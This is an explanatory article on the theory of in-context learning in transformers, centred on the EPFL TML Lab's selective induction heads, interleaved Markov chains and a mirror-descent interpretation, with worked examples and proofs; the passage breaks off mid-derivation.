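# In-context learning in transformers: the theory of EPFL's Theory of Machine Learning Lab

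## Induction heads and the problem of choosing which past token matters

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to a task using information in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually produce the fourth translation, though nobody trained it on that list. Almost all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. It is hard to determine what a transformer with billions of weights computes when it learns in context. Theorists therefore often train small transformers on artificial sequences that are simple enough for them to calculate the best possible prediction and compare it with the network's.

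Nicolas Flammarion heads the Theory of Machine Learning (TML) Lab at EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne. He is a tenure-track assistant professor who took his PhD in Paris in 2017 and then worked at Berkeley, according to EPFL's *Nicolas Flammarion*. In EPFL's *Theoretical foundation of LLMs*, the lab says it studies in-context learning by combining mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the computations inside a network, with the analysis of optimisation, which studies what solutions training will reach. Grant 212111 of the Swiss National Science Foundation supports all the main papers. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, and Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, also acknowledge an unrestricted gift from Google. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent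 Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, list a gift from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and a Google PhD fellowship. The lab is better known for its work on robustness, which is how well models handle inputs designed to make them fail, and Schmidt Sciences' *Nicolas Flammarion* lists him in a programme named Science of Trustworthy AI.

### Attention and the induction head

Inside a transformer, every position in the text carries a vector of numbers. An attention head is the component that moves information between positions. For position $i$ it computes a score $e_{ij}$ for that position and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average of the vectors $h_j$:

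$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(e_{im})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,h_j$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. If one score is much higher than the rest, its position gets nearly all the weight, and the head in effect copies from that position alone. The scores can depend on the tokens, their positions, or both, and training sets the matrices that produce these scores.

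An induction head is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Suppose a story introduces "Ursula Vance" and, a page later, reaches the word "Ursula" again. The text then has the form [A][B] … [A], and the circuit raises the probability of [B], which here is "Vance". The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends to the previous token, so the position of "Vance" also stores the fact that "Ursula" came before it. At the second "Ursula", the later head looks for positions whose stored previous token matches the current one. It finds the position of "Vance" and copies "Vance". This mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works on pairs that never occurred in training.

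Researchers at Anthropic had identified the circuit in two-layer models in 2021. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 transformers through training. Models with more than one layer went through an abrupt transition early on, when induction heads formed and most of the in-context learning appeared. The transition was visible as a bump in the training loss. Architectural changes that shifted the formation of induction heads also shifted the appearance of in-context learning, and in small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was correlational, and Olsson and colleagues called the overall case "preliminary and indirect".

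They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured few-shot learning instead, by a model's accuracy on a new case after a prompt with ten worked examples. In 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function vector heads, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) had described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. The averaged outputs of these heads form a compact code for a task, and adding that code to the model's computation makes the model perform the task without useful examples.

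Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with average outputs. Disabling function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest 2% of function vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. On the older measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models of more than 345 million parameters, though the margin shrank as models grew. Much of the conflict with the 2022 paper therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

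Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, but they saw no change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Todd and colleagues had already found three heads in the model GPT-J that scored high as both induction heads and function vector heads, and several important ones that did not behave as induction heads on random repeated text. The broad hypothesis of 2022 looks wrong for few-shot tasks, at least in models of this size. Induction heads still offer a circuit that people understand from end to end and can prove things about.

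### When every sequence has the same structure

Much of the lab's theory uses Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. The entry $P(a,b)$ of the transition matrix $P$ is the probability of token $b$ when the token it depends on is $a$.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, set up a more general task. A graph specifies, for each position, which earlier position (if any) determines its token. The graph is the same for every sequence, but each sequence comes with a newly drawn P. The transformer has to learn the graph during training, and then estimate P from the prompt. If the graph links each position to the one just before it, the task is to learn an unknown Markov chain in context, and an induction head solves it by counting. On a prompt of the form [… A, B, …, A, C, …, A], the head averages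 over B and C, the tokens that followed the earlier A's. For a last token $a$, its estimate is

$$\hat P(a,b)=\frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ followed } a}{\text{number of times anything followed } a}$$

which approaches the true probability as the sequence grows.

Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, finds this solution in a simplified two-layer transformer when at most one earlier token directly determines each token. Their proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about another. Information can only be lost along a chain of dependencies, so no earlier token is more informative about a given token than the one that directly determines it. The first layer therefore receives its strongest training signal at exactly those positions and learns to encode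 the graph in its attention weights. The proof assumes training the two layers one after the other, which is not how people train transformers in practice.

Once trained, such a model always attends to the same positions. D'Angelo and colleagues dropped the fixed graph because, in language, the same two words can be related differently in different contexts. D'Angelo and Flammarion later gave the example of a sentence about a dog, a ball and a bird that ends in a verb such as "fetch" or "chase". The dog and the ball are relevant to the verb and the bird is not, but a reader can tell this only from the rest of the sentence.

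### The interleaved Markov chain task

The lab's task reverses the earlier arrangement. P stays the same for all sequences, so a transformer can store it in its weights during training, while the structure changes from one sequence to the next and has to be inferred from the prompt. D'Angelo and Flammarion argue that no model can memorise a table of every long word pattern, because the table grows exponentially with pattern length, but a model could well store statistics for short patterns and use the context to determine which past tokens matter. They offer this as a plausible picture of large models, not a measured result.

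In the 2025 version, the structure is a single number, the lag, which is the number of steps from the current token back to the one it depends on. The alphabet $\mathcal S$ is finite, P is fixed, and the lag comes from a known set $\mathcal K$ whose largest element is $\hat k$. To generate a sequence, one draws a lag $k$ uniformly from $\mathcal K$, then draws the first $\hat k$ tokens independently according to the long-run token frequencies under P. Each later token $X_t$ is drawn from the row of P for $X_{t-k}$. The transformer sees $X_1,\dots,X_T$ but not the lag, and must predict the distribution of $X_{T+1}$. The score is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one and is zero only when they are equal.

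In an interleaved Markov chain with lag 2, the tokens at odd positions form one Markov chain and those at even positions form another, independent of the first. An ordinary induction head doesn't work here because neighbouring tokens belong to separate chains, so counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current token yields, in the long run, only the overall token frequencies. A transformer has to find the lag before copying is useful, and the selective induction head, the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues describe, does this with three layers of attention.

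### The best possible answer

Because P and the candidate lags are known, Bayesian model averaging gives the ideal prediction. It averages the predictions from all candidate lags, weighting each by that lag's probability given the sequence so far.

$$\Pr(X_{T+1}=s\mid X_{1:T})=\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}w_k\,P(X_{T+1-k},\,s),\qquad w_k=\frac{\Pr(X_{1:T}\mid k)\,\Pr(k)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal K}\Pr(X_{1:T}\mid j)\,\Pr(j)}$$

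Here the lag weight $w_k$ is the share of the prediction that goes to lag $k$. All lags are equally likely initially, and the first $\hat k$ tokens have the same probability under each lag, so both factors cancel. This leaves $w_k$ proportional to $\prod_{t=\hat k+1}^{T}P(X_{t-k},X_t)$, a product over the later tokens.

Suppose the alphabet has two tokens, A and B, and each new token depends on one earlier token. If that earlier token is A, the next token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If it is B, the next token is B with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2. The candidate lags are 1 and 2, meaning that the earlier token is either one or two positions back. In the sequence ABABAB, evidence about the lag starts at the third token.

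| Token | Probability under lag 1 | Probability under lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd (A) | B to A: 0.2 | A to A: 0.9 |
| 4th (B) | A to B: 0.1 | B to B: 0.8 |
| 5th (A) | B to A: 0.2 | A to A: 0.9 |
| 6th (B) | A to B: 0.1 | B to B: 0.8 |
| Product | 0.0004 | 0.5184 |

Both tokens tend to repeat under this P, so constant alternation is very unlikely under lag 1 but fairly likely under lag 2, which splits the sequence into AAA and BBB. Lag 2 gets the weight 0.5184 / (0.5184 + 0.0004) = 0.9992. Under lag 2, the seventh token depends on the fifth, which is A, so it is A with probability 0.9. Under lag 1, it depends on the sixth, which is B, so it is A with probability 0.2. The weighted average probability of A is 0.9992 × 0.9 + 0.0008 × 0.2, or about 0.899.

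An ordinary induction head would also predict A here, since A followed both earlier B's, but its count-based estimate of the probability would be 1. On a long lag-2 sequence from the same P, that estimate would approach about two thirds, the overall frequency of A, regardless of the recent tokens.

On long sequences the averaging hardly matters, because one lag has almost all the weight. Each new token multiplies the odds between two lags by the ratio of the token's probabilities under those lags, so the odds tend to grow exponentially. In the unusually clear case of ABABAB, each further pair of alternating tokens multiplies the odds for lag 2 by 36. For typical lag-2 sequences from this P, the factor averages about 1.75 per token, so the odds still reach roughly 70,000 to one after twenty tokens. Bayesian model averaging then amounts to maximum likelihood. It selects the lag under which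 the observed sequence is most probable and predicts with that lag alone.

Maximum likelihood and the Bayesian average give different predictions on short sequences. After ABA there is one informative token, and lag 2 has a weight of only 0.82. Maximum likelihood would use only lag 2 and give B a probability of 0.8 as the next token, while the Bayesian average also allows for a different lag and gives 0.67.

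A transformer could in principle ignore the lags and count patterns instead, because a sequence with lag $k$ is a special case of a chain in which each token depends on the $k$ tokens before it. Varre and colleagues define the general tool, the k-gram estimator, which finds earlier occurrences of the last $k-1$ tokens and counts what followed them. The induction head of Nichani and colleagues is the case $k=2$. To cover every candidate lag, each pattern must include $\hat k$ past tokens plus the one to predict, so there are $|\mathcal S|^{\hat k+1}$ possible patterns. D'Angelo and colleagues point out that the amount of data needed grows at the same rate.

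With five tokens, there are 625 patterns if the largest lag is 3 and 15,625 if it is 5. The training sequences had 128 tokens, too few to show most of those patterns even once. Counting also makes no use of P, which is the same in every sequence. The prompt is needed only to determine which of a handful of lags applies.

### The disentangled transformer

To describe precisely how a transformer could make such a selection, the lab uses a modified architecture. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, so everything the network has computed about a position is stored in the same vector of a few hundred or few thousand numbers. Different pieces of information can overlap, which makes it hard to tell which part of the vector holds what. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided this by making each component write to its own part of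 the vector. Nichani and colleagues formalized the idea as the disentangled transformer, an attention-only transformer that appends each layer's output to its input instead of adding it.

In the form that D'Angelo and colleagues use for the lag task, the input vector at each position has $|\mathcal S|+T$ entries, all zero except for a 1 that marks the token and a 1 that marks the position. A layer with $H$ heads multiplies the length of the vector by $1+H$. With five possible tokens and sequences of length 128, three layers with one head each increase the length from 133 entries to 266, 532 and then 1,064. This form makes the vectors easier to interpret, but their growth makes it practical only in small models.

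This setup is practical for theorists because a single matrix per head determines the attention scores, and that matrix divides into blocks with separate functions, such as comparing tokens with tokens or positions with positions. A theorist can write the blocks down by hand, prove what the resulting network computes, and compare them with the weights that training produces. When Nichani and colleagues did this for their own task, nearly all the blocks in the trained network stayed close to zero, and the few that grew were the ones their construction used.

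They also proved that disentangled transformers can compute the same functions as standard transformers made only of attention layers. Disentangled transformers leave out multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each position separately between the attention layers of an ordinary language model, so the equivalence does not extend to models that include them.

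## How three attention layers select the right lag

D'Angelo and colleagues wrote the weights of a three-layer disentangled transformer by hand so that it finds the lag and uses it. Layer 1 scores every candidate lag on every token. Layer 2 collects those scores at the current position. Layer 3 averages them for each lag and copies the earlier token that the next one would depend on under the best-scoring lag. They proved that the network computes a specific formula whenever the candidate lags are consecutive numbers, such as 1, 2 and 3. The proof shows only that a transformer can work this way, so they also trained models on the task and compared them with the handwritten one.

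### Layer 1: scoring each lag on each token

Attention weights come from exponentiating the scores and dividing by the total, a step called the softmax. Scores that are logarithms of probabilities therefore turn back into probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, and layer 1 relies on this. One block of its attention matrix holds the logarithm of every entry of P, so the score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ includes $\log P(X_j,X_i)$. Another block adds a large constant to the score if $j$ lies a candidate lag back from $i$, and subtracts the same constant if it doesn't. Positions at any other distance then get practically no weight. For a candidate lag $k$, the attention from position $i$ to position $i-k$ is

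$$\tilde p_{i,k}=\frac{P(X_{i-k},X_i)}{\sum_{l\in\mathcal K}P(X_{i-l},X_i)}$$

This is the normalised transition probability, which is the probability of token $i$ under lag $k$ divided by the sum of its probabilities under all candidate lags. It is high when lag $k$ gives the token a higher probability than the other lags do.

Take the sequence ABABAB again, with candidate lags 1 and 2 and the same P as before (A leads to A with probability 0.9, B leads to B with probability 0.8). The third token, A, has probability 0.2 under lag 1 and 0.9 under lag 2. Dividing each by their sum, 1.1, gives 0.182 and 0.818. The fourth token, B, has probabilities 0.1 and 0.8, which become 0.111 and 0.889 after the same division. The fifth and sixth tokens repeat these values.

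Layer 1 also has to store these numbers where later layers can use them. The position marker in each input vector is a list of zeros with a 1 in the slot for that vector's position, so a head's weighted average of these markers is a list of the weights. Position 6 therefore has 0.111 in slot 5, one step back, and 0.889 in slot 4, two steps back.

### Layer 2: collecting the scores without mixing them

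After layer 1, each position holds only the scores for its own token. The simplest way to collect them would be one head that averages over all positions, but the slots overlap:

| Slot | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lag 2: 0.818 | | | |
| 2 | lag 1: 0.182 | lag 2: 0.889 | | |
| 3 | | lag 1: 0.111 | lag 2: 0.818 | |
| 4 | | | lag 1: 0.182 | lag 2: 0.889 |
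| 5 | | | | lag 1: 0.111 |

Averaging positions 5 and 6 would combine a score for lag 1 with a score for lag 2 in slot 4, and layer 3 could not separate them. With $K$ consecutive candidate lags, each position fills $K$ neighbouring slots, so positions $K$ steps apart never fill the same slot. Each head in layer 2 therefore attends equally to every $K$-th position. It skips the first $\hat k$ tokens, where $\hat k$ is the largest lag, because they carry no information about the lag. A single head would miss most positions, so the construction uses $K$ heads, each shifted by one step.

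For ABABAB, two heads attend from the last position, one to positions 4 and 6 and the other to positions 3 and 5. Columns 4 and 6 of the table share no slot, and neither do columns 3 and 5, so all eight scores reach position 6 unmixed. Each score is halved because each head divides its attention between two positions.

The drawback is that layer 2 makes the vector at each position longer. With five possible tokens and sequences of 128 tokens, the vector grows from 266 numbers to 1,064 with three lags and to 1,596 with five.

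### Layer 3: averaging, weighting and copying

At position $T$, the network has to predict token $T+1$. Under lag $k$, that token depends on position $T+1-k$, which is the current position for lag 1 and the previous one for lag 2. Layer 3, like layer 1, uses a large constant to restrict attention to these $K$ candidate positions. Each candidate's attention score must then depend only on the total evidence for its lag.

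This is difficult because the same slot can hold scores for different lags in different heads. The head that read positions 4 and 6 puts the scores for lag 1 in slots 3 and 5 and those for lag 2 in slots 2 and 4. The head that read positions 3 and 5 puts the scores for lag 1 in slots 2 and 4 and those for lag 2 in slots 1 and 3. To pick the right slots, the construction uses a record of where each layer 2 head attended, which the head leaves at each position when it averages position markers. A block of the layer 3 matrix converts the record at each candidate position into a mask that keeps the slots for that candidate's lag and sets the others to zero. The candidate's score is the sum of the slots the mask keeps.

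The softmax turns these scores into lag weights:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar p_k)}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal K}\exp(\beta\,\bar p_m)},\qquad \bar p_k=\frac{1}{T-\hat k}\sum_{i=\hat k+1}^{T}\tilde p_{i,k}$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average score of lag $k$, and $\beta$ is a number in the layer 3 matrix that sets how sharply the head favours the best lag. At $\beta=0$ all lags get equal weight, and at very large $\beta$ the lag with the highest average gets nearly all of it. The formula is exact when every layer 2 head reads the same number of positions, as in ABABAB, and is a close approximation on long sequences.

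For ABABAB the average scores are 0.146 for lag 1 and 0.854 for lag 2. At $\beta=5$, lag 2 gets a weight of 0.972. Layer 3 then copies almost entirely from position 5, which holds an A, and slightly from position 6, which holds a B. The output layer contains P and uses it to look up what follows the copied token. The probability that the next token is A is 0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.2, or 0.880.

The exact Bayesian answer was 0.899, with a weight of 0.9992 on lag 2. The circuit's answer differs because it averages normalised transition probabilities, whereas the Bayesian calculation multiplies the raw ones. At $\beta=100$, the value in the handwritten networks that D'Angelo and colleagues tested, lag 1 has almost no weight and the prediction is 0.9, the same as maximum likelihood.

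The selective induction head copies the token that the next one depends on, and the prediction comes from P, whereas an ordinary induction head copies the predicted token itself.

### Versions with fewer heads

With only one head in layer 2, the network runs the same algorithm on about $1/K$ of the evidence, so the wrong lag is more likely to score best by chance. In a sequence of 128 tokens, the head reads 42 of the 125 informative positions with lags 1 to 3, and 25 of 123 with lags 1 to 5. In ABABAB it would read only positions 4 and 6, and the average scores would be 0.111 for lag 1 and 0.889 for lag 2. In this example, the smaller sample happens to favour lag 2 slightly more than the full evidence does.

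If there are only two candidate lags, one head can use all the evidence. D'Angelo and colleagues found this construction after noticing in experiments that a second head wasn't necessary. Its layer 3 compares the records at the two candidate positions, and between them those records cover the whole sequence. In ABABAB, position 6 is the candidate for lag 1 and holds the scores from positions 4 and 6. Position 5 is the candidate for lag 2 and holds the scores from positions 3 and 5. Layer 3 gives each candidate the evidence for its own lag minus the evidence for the other lag:

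- position 6 (lag 1): 0.111 − 0.889 = −0.778
- position 5 (lag 2): 0.818 − 0.182 = 0.636

With two candidates, the softmax depends only on the gap between their scores, and this gap of 1.414 contains the evidence from all four positions. It is twice the gap between the average scores in the original construction, so half the $\beta$ gives the same lag weights.

When a set of lags has gaps, the number of heads needed depends on which lags it contains. With lags 1 and 3, a head can read two neighbouring positions and then skip two, because nothing fills the slot for lag 2. Two heads then suffice even without the subtraction trick. With lags 1, 3 and 4, neighbouring positions collide, because the lag 3 score of position 11 and the lag 4 score of position 12 both go in slot 8. The construction then needs four heads for three lags. D'Angelo and colleagues give worked examples for such sets but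 no general formula. One can always treat the set as the full range from its smallest lag to its largest.

Layer 2 needs several heads because the scores are stored by position. D'Angelo and Flammarion later kept the idea of layer 1 but used relative positions, which describe how far apart two tokens are. Each lag then has its own slot, so scores for different lags never collide and a single head in layer 2 can average over the whole sequence.

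### What trained models learn

D'Angelo and colleagues trained disentangled and standard transformers, each with three layers, on the lag task. They used an alphabet of five tokens and sequences of 128 tokens, and reported no differences for other alphabet sizes. They trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, using a new batch of 256 sequences at each step. The standard models used learned embeddings of 64 or 128 numbers per position. The lag sets were {1,2,3}, {1,2,3,4,5}, {1,3,4} and {1,3}. They measured the KL divergence at each point in the sequence.

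With enough heads, the handwritten network matched maximum likelihood, and both kinds of trained model matched the handwritten network. For the two-lag set {1,3}, the trained models came closer to the Bayesian average than to maximum likelihood on short sequences. A model that always uses only one lag could not do that, so here the trained models seem to divide their weight between the two lags when there is little evidence.

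D'Angelo and colleagues also varied the number of layers and heads in the standard models. On lags {1,2,3}, two-layer models failed with every combination of one or three heads per layer. This result is specific to those models and that training, so it doesn't prove that two layers can never be enough. Models with four or five layers did no better than models with three. On lags {1,2,3,4,5}, performance approached maximum likelihood as the number of heads in layer 2 rose from one to five, and adding a sixth and seventh head didn't improve it.

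The gains stop at five heads for five lags, as the construction predicts. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this to maximum likelihood being optimal, which is true only for long sequences.

Two networks can make the same predictions by different methods, so D'Angelo and colleagues also compared attention maps, which plot how much each position attends to each earlier one. For lags 3, 5 and 7, they used a sequence whose true lag was 3. In layers 1 and 3, the maps of the trained standard model, the trained disentangled model and the handwritten network were nearly identical. The attention in layer 1 followed $\log P$, although nobody had put $P$ into the trained models. In layer 3, attention concentrated on the position given by the true lag. For the lag sets {1,2,3} and {1,3,4}, they showed maps for every possible true lag, and the attention in layer 3 moved to the correct position each time.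 The weights were the same in every case, so the change had to come from the sequence.

### Where the comparison falls short

Layer 2's attention maps in the trained models have a diagonal pattern similar to the construction's, but the details differ. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that this is because the scores can be validly combined in many ways. The difference matters more when there are few heads. Trained models with one head in layer 2 predicted better than the handwritten single-head network, so they must be using evidence that it discards. With five lags and only one, two or three heads, layers 1 and 3 still looked as expected, but layer 2 seemed to combine several pieces of information in "a mechanism we could not yet interpret".

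Standard models with 64 numbers per position performed as well as the larger ones on sequences of 128 tokens. Since 64 numbers cannot give each of 128 positions a separate slot, these models must store the scores in a more compact form. The construction therefore seems to describe layers 1 and 3 well, but layer 2 only roughly.

The evidence also includes no interventions on the trained circuit, such as disabling heads, as Olsson and colleagues did. The appendices add more losses, attention maps and numerical checks of the statistical claim behind the score. A direct test would alter the stored scores for one lag after layer 2 and check whether layer 3 switches to another lag. Without this test, the maps show where each layer attends, but not which stored information determines the choice in layer 3. The gap is less serious than it would be in a large language model, because these networks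 are small and only attention moves information between positions.

In a September 2025 revision of the paper, D'Angelo and colleagues write that they believe the mechanism by which these simple circuits form is also behind the more complex reasoning of larger models. The conclusion of the conference version does not include this claim. It is a conjecture, and neither version reports an experiment on a large model.

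### Context-dependent induction heads in language models

Other researchers have found that some induction heads in language models use context to select what to copy. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied a group of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a line from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads barely attended to it.

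They then made three scrambled versions of the line and presented each three times, in random order. All three contain the same words, so a word has different successors in different versions, and matching the current word alone doesn't determine which successor to copy. Most of the heads attended more to the successor from the matching version. One of them attended to all versions equally at first and began to attend more to the right one after the third repetition. The evidence consists of attention maps from one model.

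Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) followed up with interventions in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*. Disabling all induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to chance on similar sequences of random tokens, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they also disabled a single layer-13 head that attends to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context.

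This resembles the selective induction head in outline: earlier layers gather information about the context, and a later head uses it to select where to copy from. But the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues selects among fixed distances by averaging scores that depend on a stored P, while the Qwen heads select among earlier occurrences of the same token. Saanum and colleagues suggest that the Qwen heads do this by matching a longer stretch of the preceding text, which is closer to a k-gram estimator than to a comparison of lags. Neither study found a head that adds up evidence for competing rules.

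## Why the circuit's score works, and what happens when several lags matter

The selective induction head averages normalised transition probabilities, whereas Bayesian model averaging multiplies the raw ones, or equivalently sums their logarithms. A single nearly impossible token can therefore rule out a lag in the Bayesian calculation, but it can shift the circuit's average by at most 1/n, where n is the number of informative tokens.

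The Bayesian score comes with a standard guarantee: on average, no wrong distribution gives the data a higher log-probability than the true one. The circuit's score needs a guarantee of its own. D'Angelo and colleagues state it as a claim about expected values. If the true lag is $k$, then for every candidate lag $r$

$$\mathbb E[\tilde p_{i,r}]\;\le\;\mathbb E[\tilde p_{i,k}]$$

where $\tilde p_{i,k}$ is the normalised transition probability. On a long sequence each lag's average score settles at its expected value. If the true lag's value is strictly the highest and $\beta$ is large, the circuit ends up choosing the same lag as maximum likelihood.

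### The proof for two lags

Let $p$ be the row of P for the token $k$ steps back and $q$ the row for the token $r$ steps back. Since $k$ is the true lag, the next token follows the distribution $p$. The expected scores are therefore

$$\text{true lag: }\sum_s\frac{p(s)^2}{p(s)+q(s)},\qquad \text{wrong lag: }\sum_s\frac{p(s)\,q(s)}{p(s)+q(s)}$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the first sum doesn't change its value, because $\sum_s \frac{p(s)^2-q(s)^2}{p(s)+q(s)}=\sum_s (p(s)-q(s))=0$. One can therefore replace the first sum by the average of the two versions, and the gap between the lags becomes

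$$\frac12\sum_s\frac{(p(s)-q(s))^2}{p(s)+q(s)}\;\ge\;0$$

D'Angelo and colleagues finish with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead, but writing the gap out also shows when the lags tie.

In the running example, the rows of P are (0.9, 0.1) for A and (0.2, 0.8) for B. When the tokens at the two lags differ, the true lag's expected score is 0.747 and the other's is 0.253. When the tokens are the same, both scores are 0.5. In a lag-2 sequence, neighbouring tokens belong to separate chains and differ 4/9 of the time, so the average scores settle at about 0.61 for lag 2 and 0.39 for the other lag. As the sequence grows, the circuit's weight on lag 2 levels off near 0.75 at $\beta=5$, while the Bayesian weight approaches 1. At $\beta=100$ the difference between the two weights disappears.

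The inequality isn't strict, so scores can tie. If all rows of P are identical, each token is independent of the past and every lag gets the same score. No method could then find the true lag, but prediction wouldn't require it. D'Angelo and colleagues also assume that every token can eventually follow every other and that the chain has no fixed cycle. Without the second condition, a P under which A always leads to B and B always leads to A could produce ABABAB under either lag 1 or lag 3, making the two lags indistinguishable. With both conditions and only two candidate lags, an exact tie occurs only if the rows are identical. If the rows are merely similar, the gap between the scores is small, and the circuit needs a long sequence to detect it.

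### What remains unproved

A third lag adds a term to the denominator, and the argument above no longer holds. Suppose the token at the true lag leads to A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, the token at a wrong lag has these probabilities reversed, and the token at a third lag almost always leads to A. The wrong lag then has a higher expected score than the true lag, 0.371 compared with 0.354. A general proof has to show that other histories always outweigh cases like this one.

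D'Angelo and colleagues prove the inequality for any number of lags if the tokens at those lags are independent. With lags 1, 2 and 3, the tokens are independent when the true lag is 3, because the last three tokens then belong to separate chains, but not when the true lag is 1 or 2. They remark that similar techniques work when P is symmetric. They also prove the inequality for scores without normalisation, but this result doesn't cover the circuit because the softmax in layer 1 always normalises.

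In the abstract they say they prove that the mechanism converges to maximum likelihood, but in the body they limit this to "certain cases" and leave the general proof to future work. The September 2025 revision doesn't change this. The rest of the support comes from a simulation with 12 lags between 1 and 30 and 1,000 random transition matrices for an alphabet of ten tokens. For each matrix and each lag, they generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, and the true lag had the highest average score every time. This is good evidence for typical matrices, but random draws would easily miss a rare, specially structured exception.

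No general proof seems to have appeared since. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves two related inequalities. The first is a strict version for log-probabilities, which the Bayesian calculation uses. It requires that every transition and every token have positive probability and that the true source carry some information about the token. The second divides each probability by the token's long-run frequency. The circuit's denominator is harder to handle because it changes with the tokens at the other lags.

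### When each token picks its own lag

In language, more than one earlier word usually matters. D'Angelo and Flammarion therefore replaced the single lag with a mixture of transition distributions, a model that Adrian Raftery introduced in 1985. Each sequence has hidden lag weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that sum to one. Every new token picks lag $k$ with probability $w_k$ and then follows the row of P for the token $k$ steps back:

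$$\Pr(X_t=s\mid \text{past})=\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_k\,P(X_{t-k},s)$$

All sequences again share the same P, but each sequence has its own weights, drawn uniformly from all possible sets of weights. The 2025 task is the extreme case where one weight is 1. With five tokens and four lags, the model has 23 free parameters, compared with 2,500 for a chain that can depend on the last four tokens in any way.

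A transformer now has to estimate proportions, and the ideal answer is much harder to compute. The Bayesian weight for lag $k$ after $T$ tokens is $(1+n_k)/T$, where $n_k$ is the expected number of tokens that used lag $k$. This expectation is taken over every way of assigning lags to tokens. With four lags and 64 tokens, there are $4^{60}$ assignments, about $10^{36}$, so D'Angelo and Flammarion approximated the answer by random sampling.

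### One step of mirror descent

A cheaper approach is to search for the weights that make the sequence most probable. Their log-likelihood is

$$\ell(w)=\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\log\sum_{k=1}^m w_k P(X_{t-k},X_t),\qquad g_k=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k}=\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\frac{P(X_{t-k},X_t)}{\sum_j w_jP(X_{t-j},X_t)}$$

Ordinary gradient steps add a multiple of $g_k$ to each weight, which can make weights negative or change their sum. Mirror descent avoids this by choosing, at each step, the new weights that maximise $\sum_k g_k w_k-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,w^{\text{old}})$. The first term follows the gradient, and the second penalises moving far from the old weights in KL divergence. A larger step size $\eta$ weakens this penalty. The solution multiplies each old weight by $\exp(\eta g_k)$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

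Now start from equal weights, $w_k=1/m$. The $1/m$ in the denominator of the gradient becomes a factor $m$ in front, and what remains is the sum of the normalised transition probabilities, $g_k=m\sum_t\tilde p_{t,k}$. One step therefore gives

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\!\big(\eta\, m\sum_t\tilde p_{t,k}\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(\eta\, m\sum_t\tilde p_{t,j}\big)}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar p_k)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta\,\bar p_j)},\qquad \beta=\eta\,m\,(T-m)$$

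This is the 2025 circuit's formula. The normalisation that made its score hard to justify is part of a gradient, and $\beta$ is a rescaled step size. The network does not need a general optimiser to compute the formula, because it involves only one gradient step from a fixed starting point.

Expectation–maximisation, the usual method for models with hidden variables, uses the same quantities as mirror descent. Starting from equal weights, one step of it gives the average scores $\bar p_k$ as the new weights. The output of layer 2 is therefore already one step of expectation–maximisation, and the softmax in layer 3 turns it into a step of mirror descent.

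The 2026 construction needs only one head per layer because it uses relative positions. When the head in layer 1 attends $k$ steps back, it adds a vector with a 1 in slot $k$, so every position stores its scores in the same $m$ slots. With five tokens and three lags, the vector after layer 2 has 29 numbers, compared with 1,064 in the older construction for sequences of 128 tokens.

### How close one step comes to the Bayesian answer

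With no evidence, both methods give every lag the weight $1/m$. D'Angelo and Flammarion asked how each answer changes when a little evidence arrives. To first order in the gradient, with $\bar g$ as the average of the $g_k$,

$$\text{one step: }\frac1m+\frac{\eta}{m}(g_k-\bar g),\qquad \text{Bayesian: }\frac1m+\frac{1}{m(m+1)}(g_k-\bar g)$$

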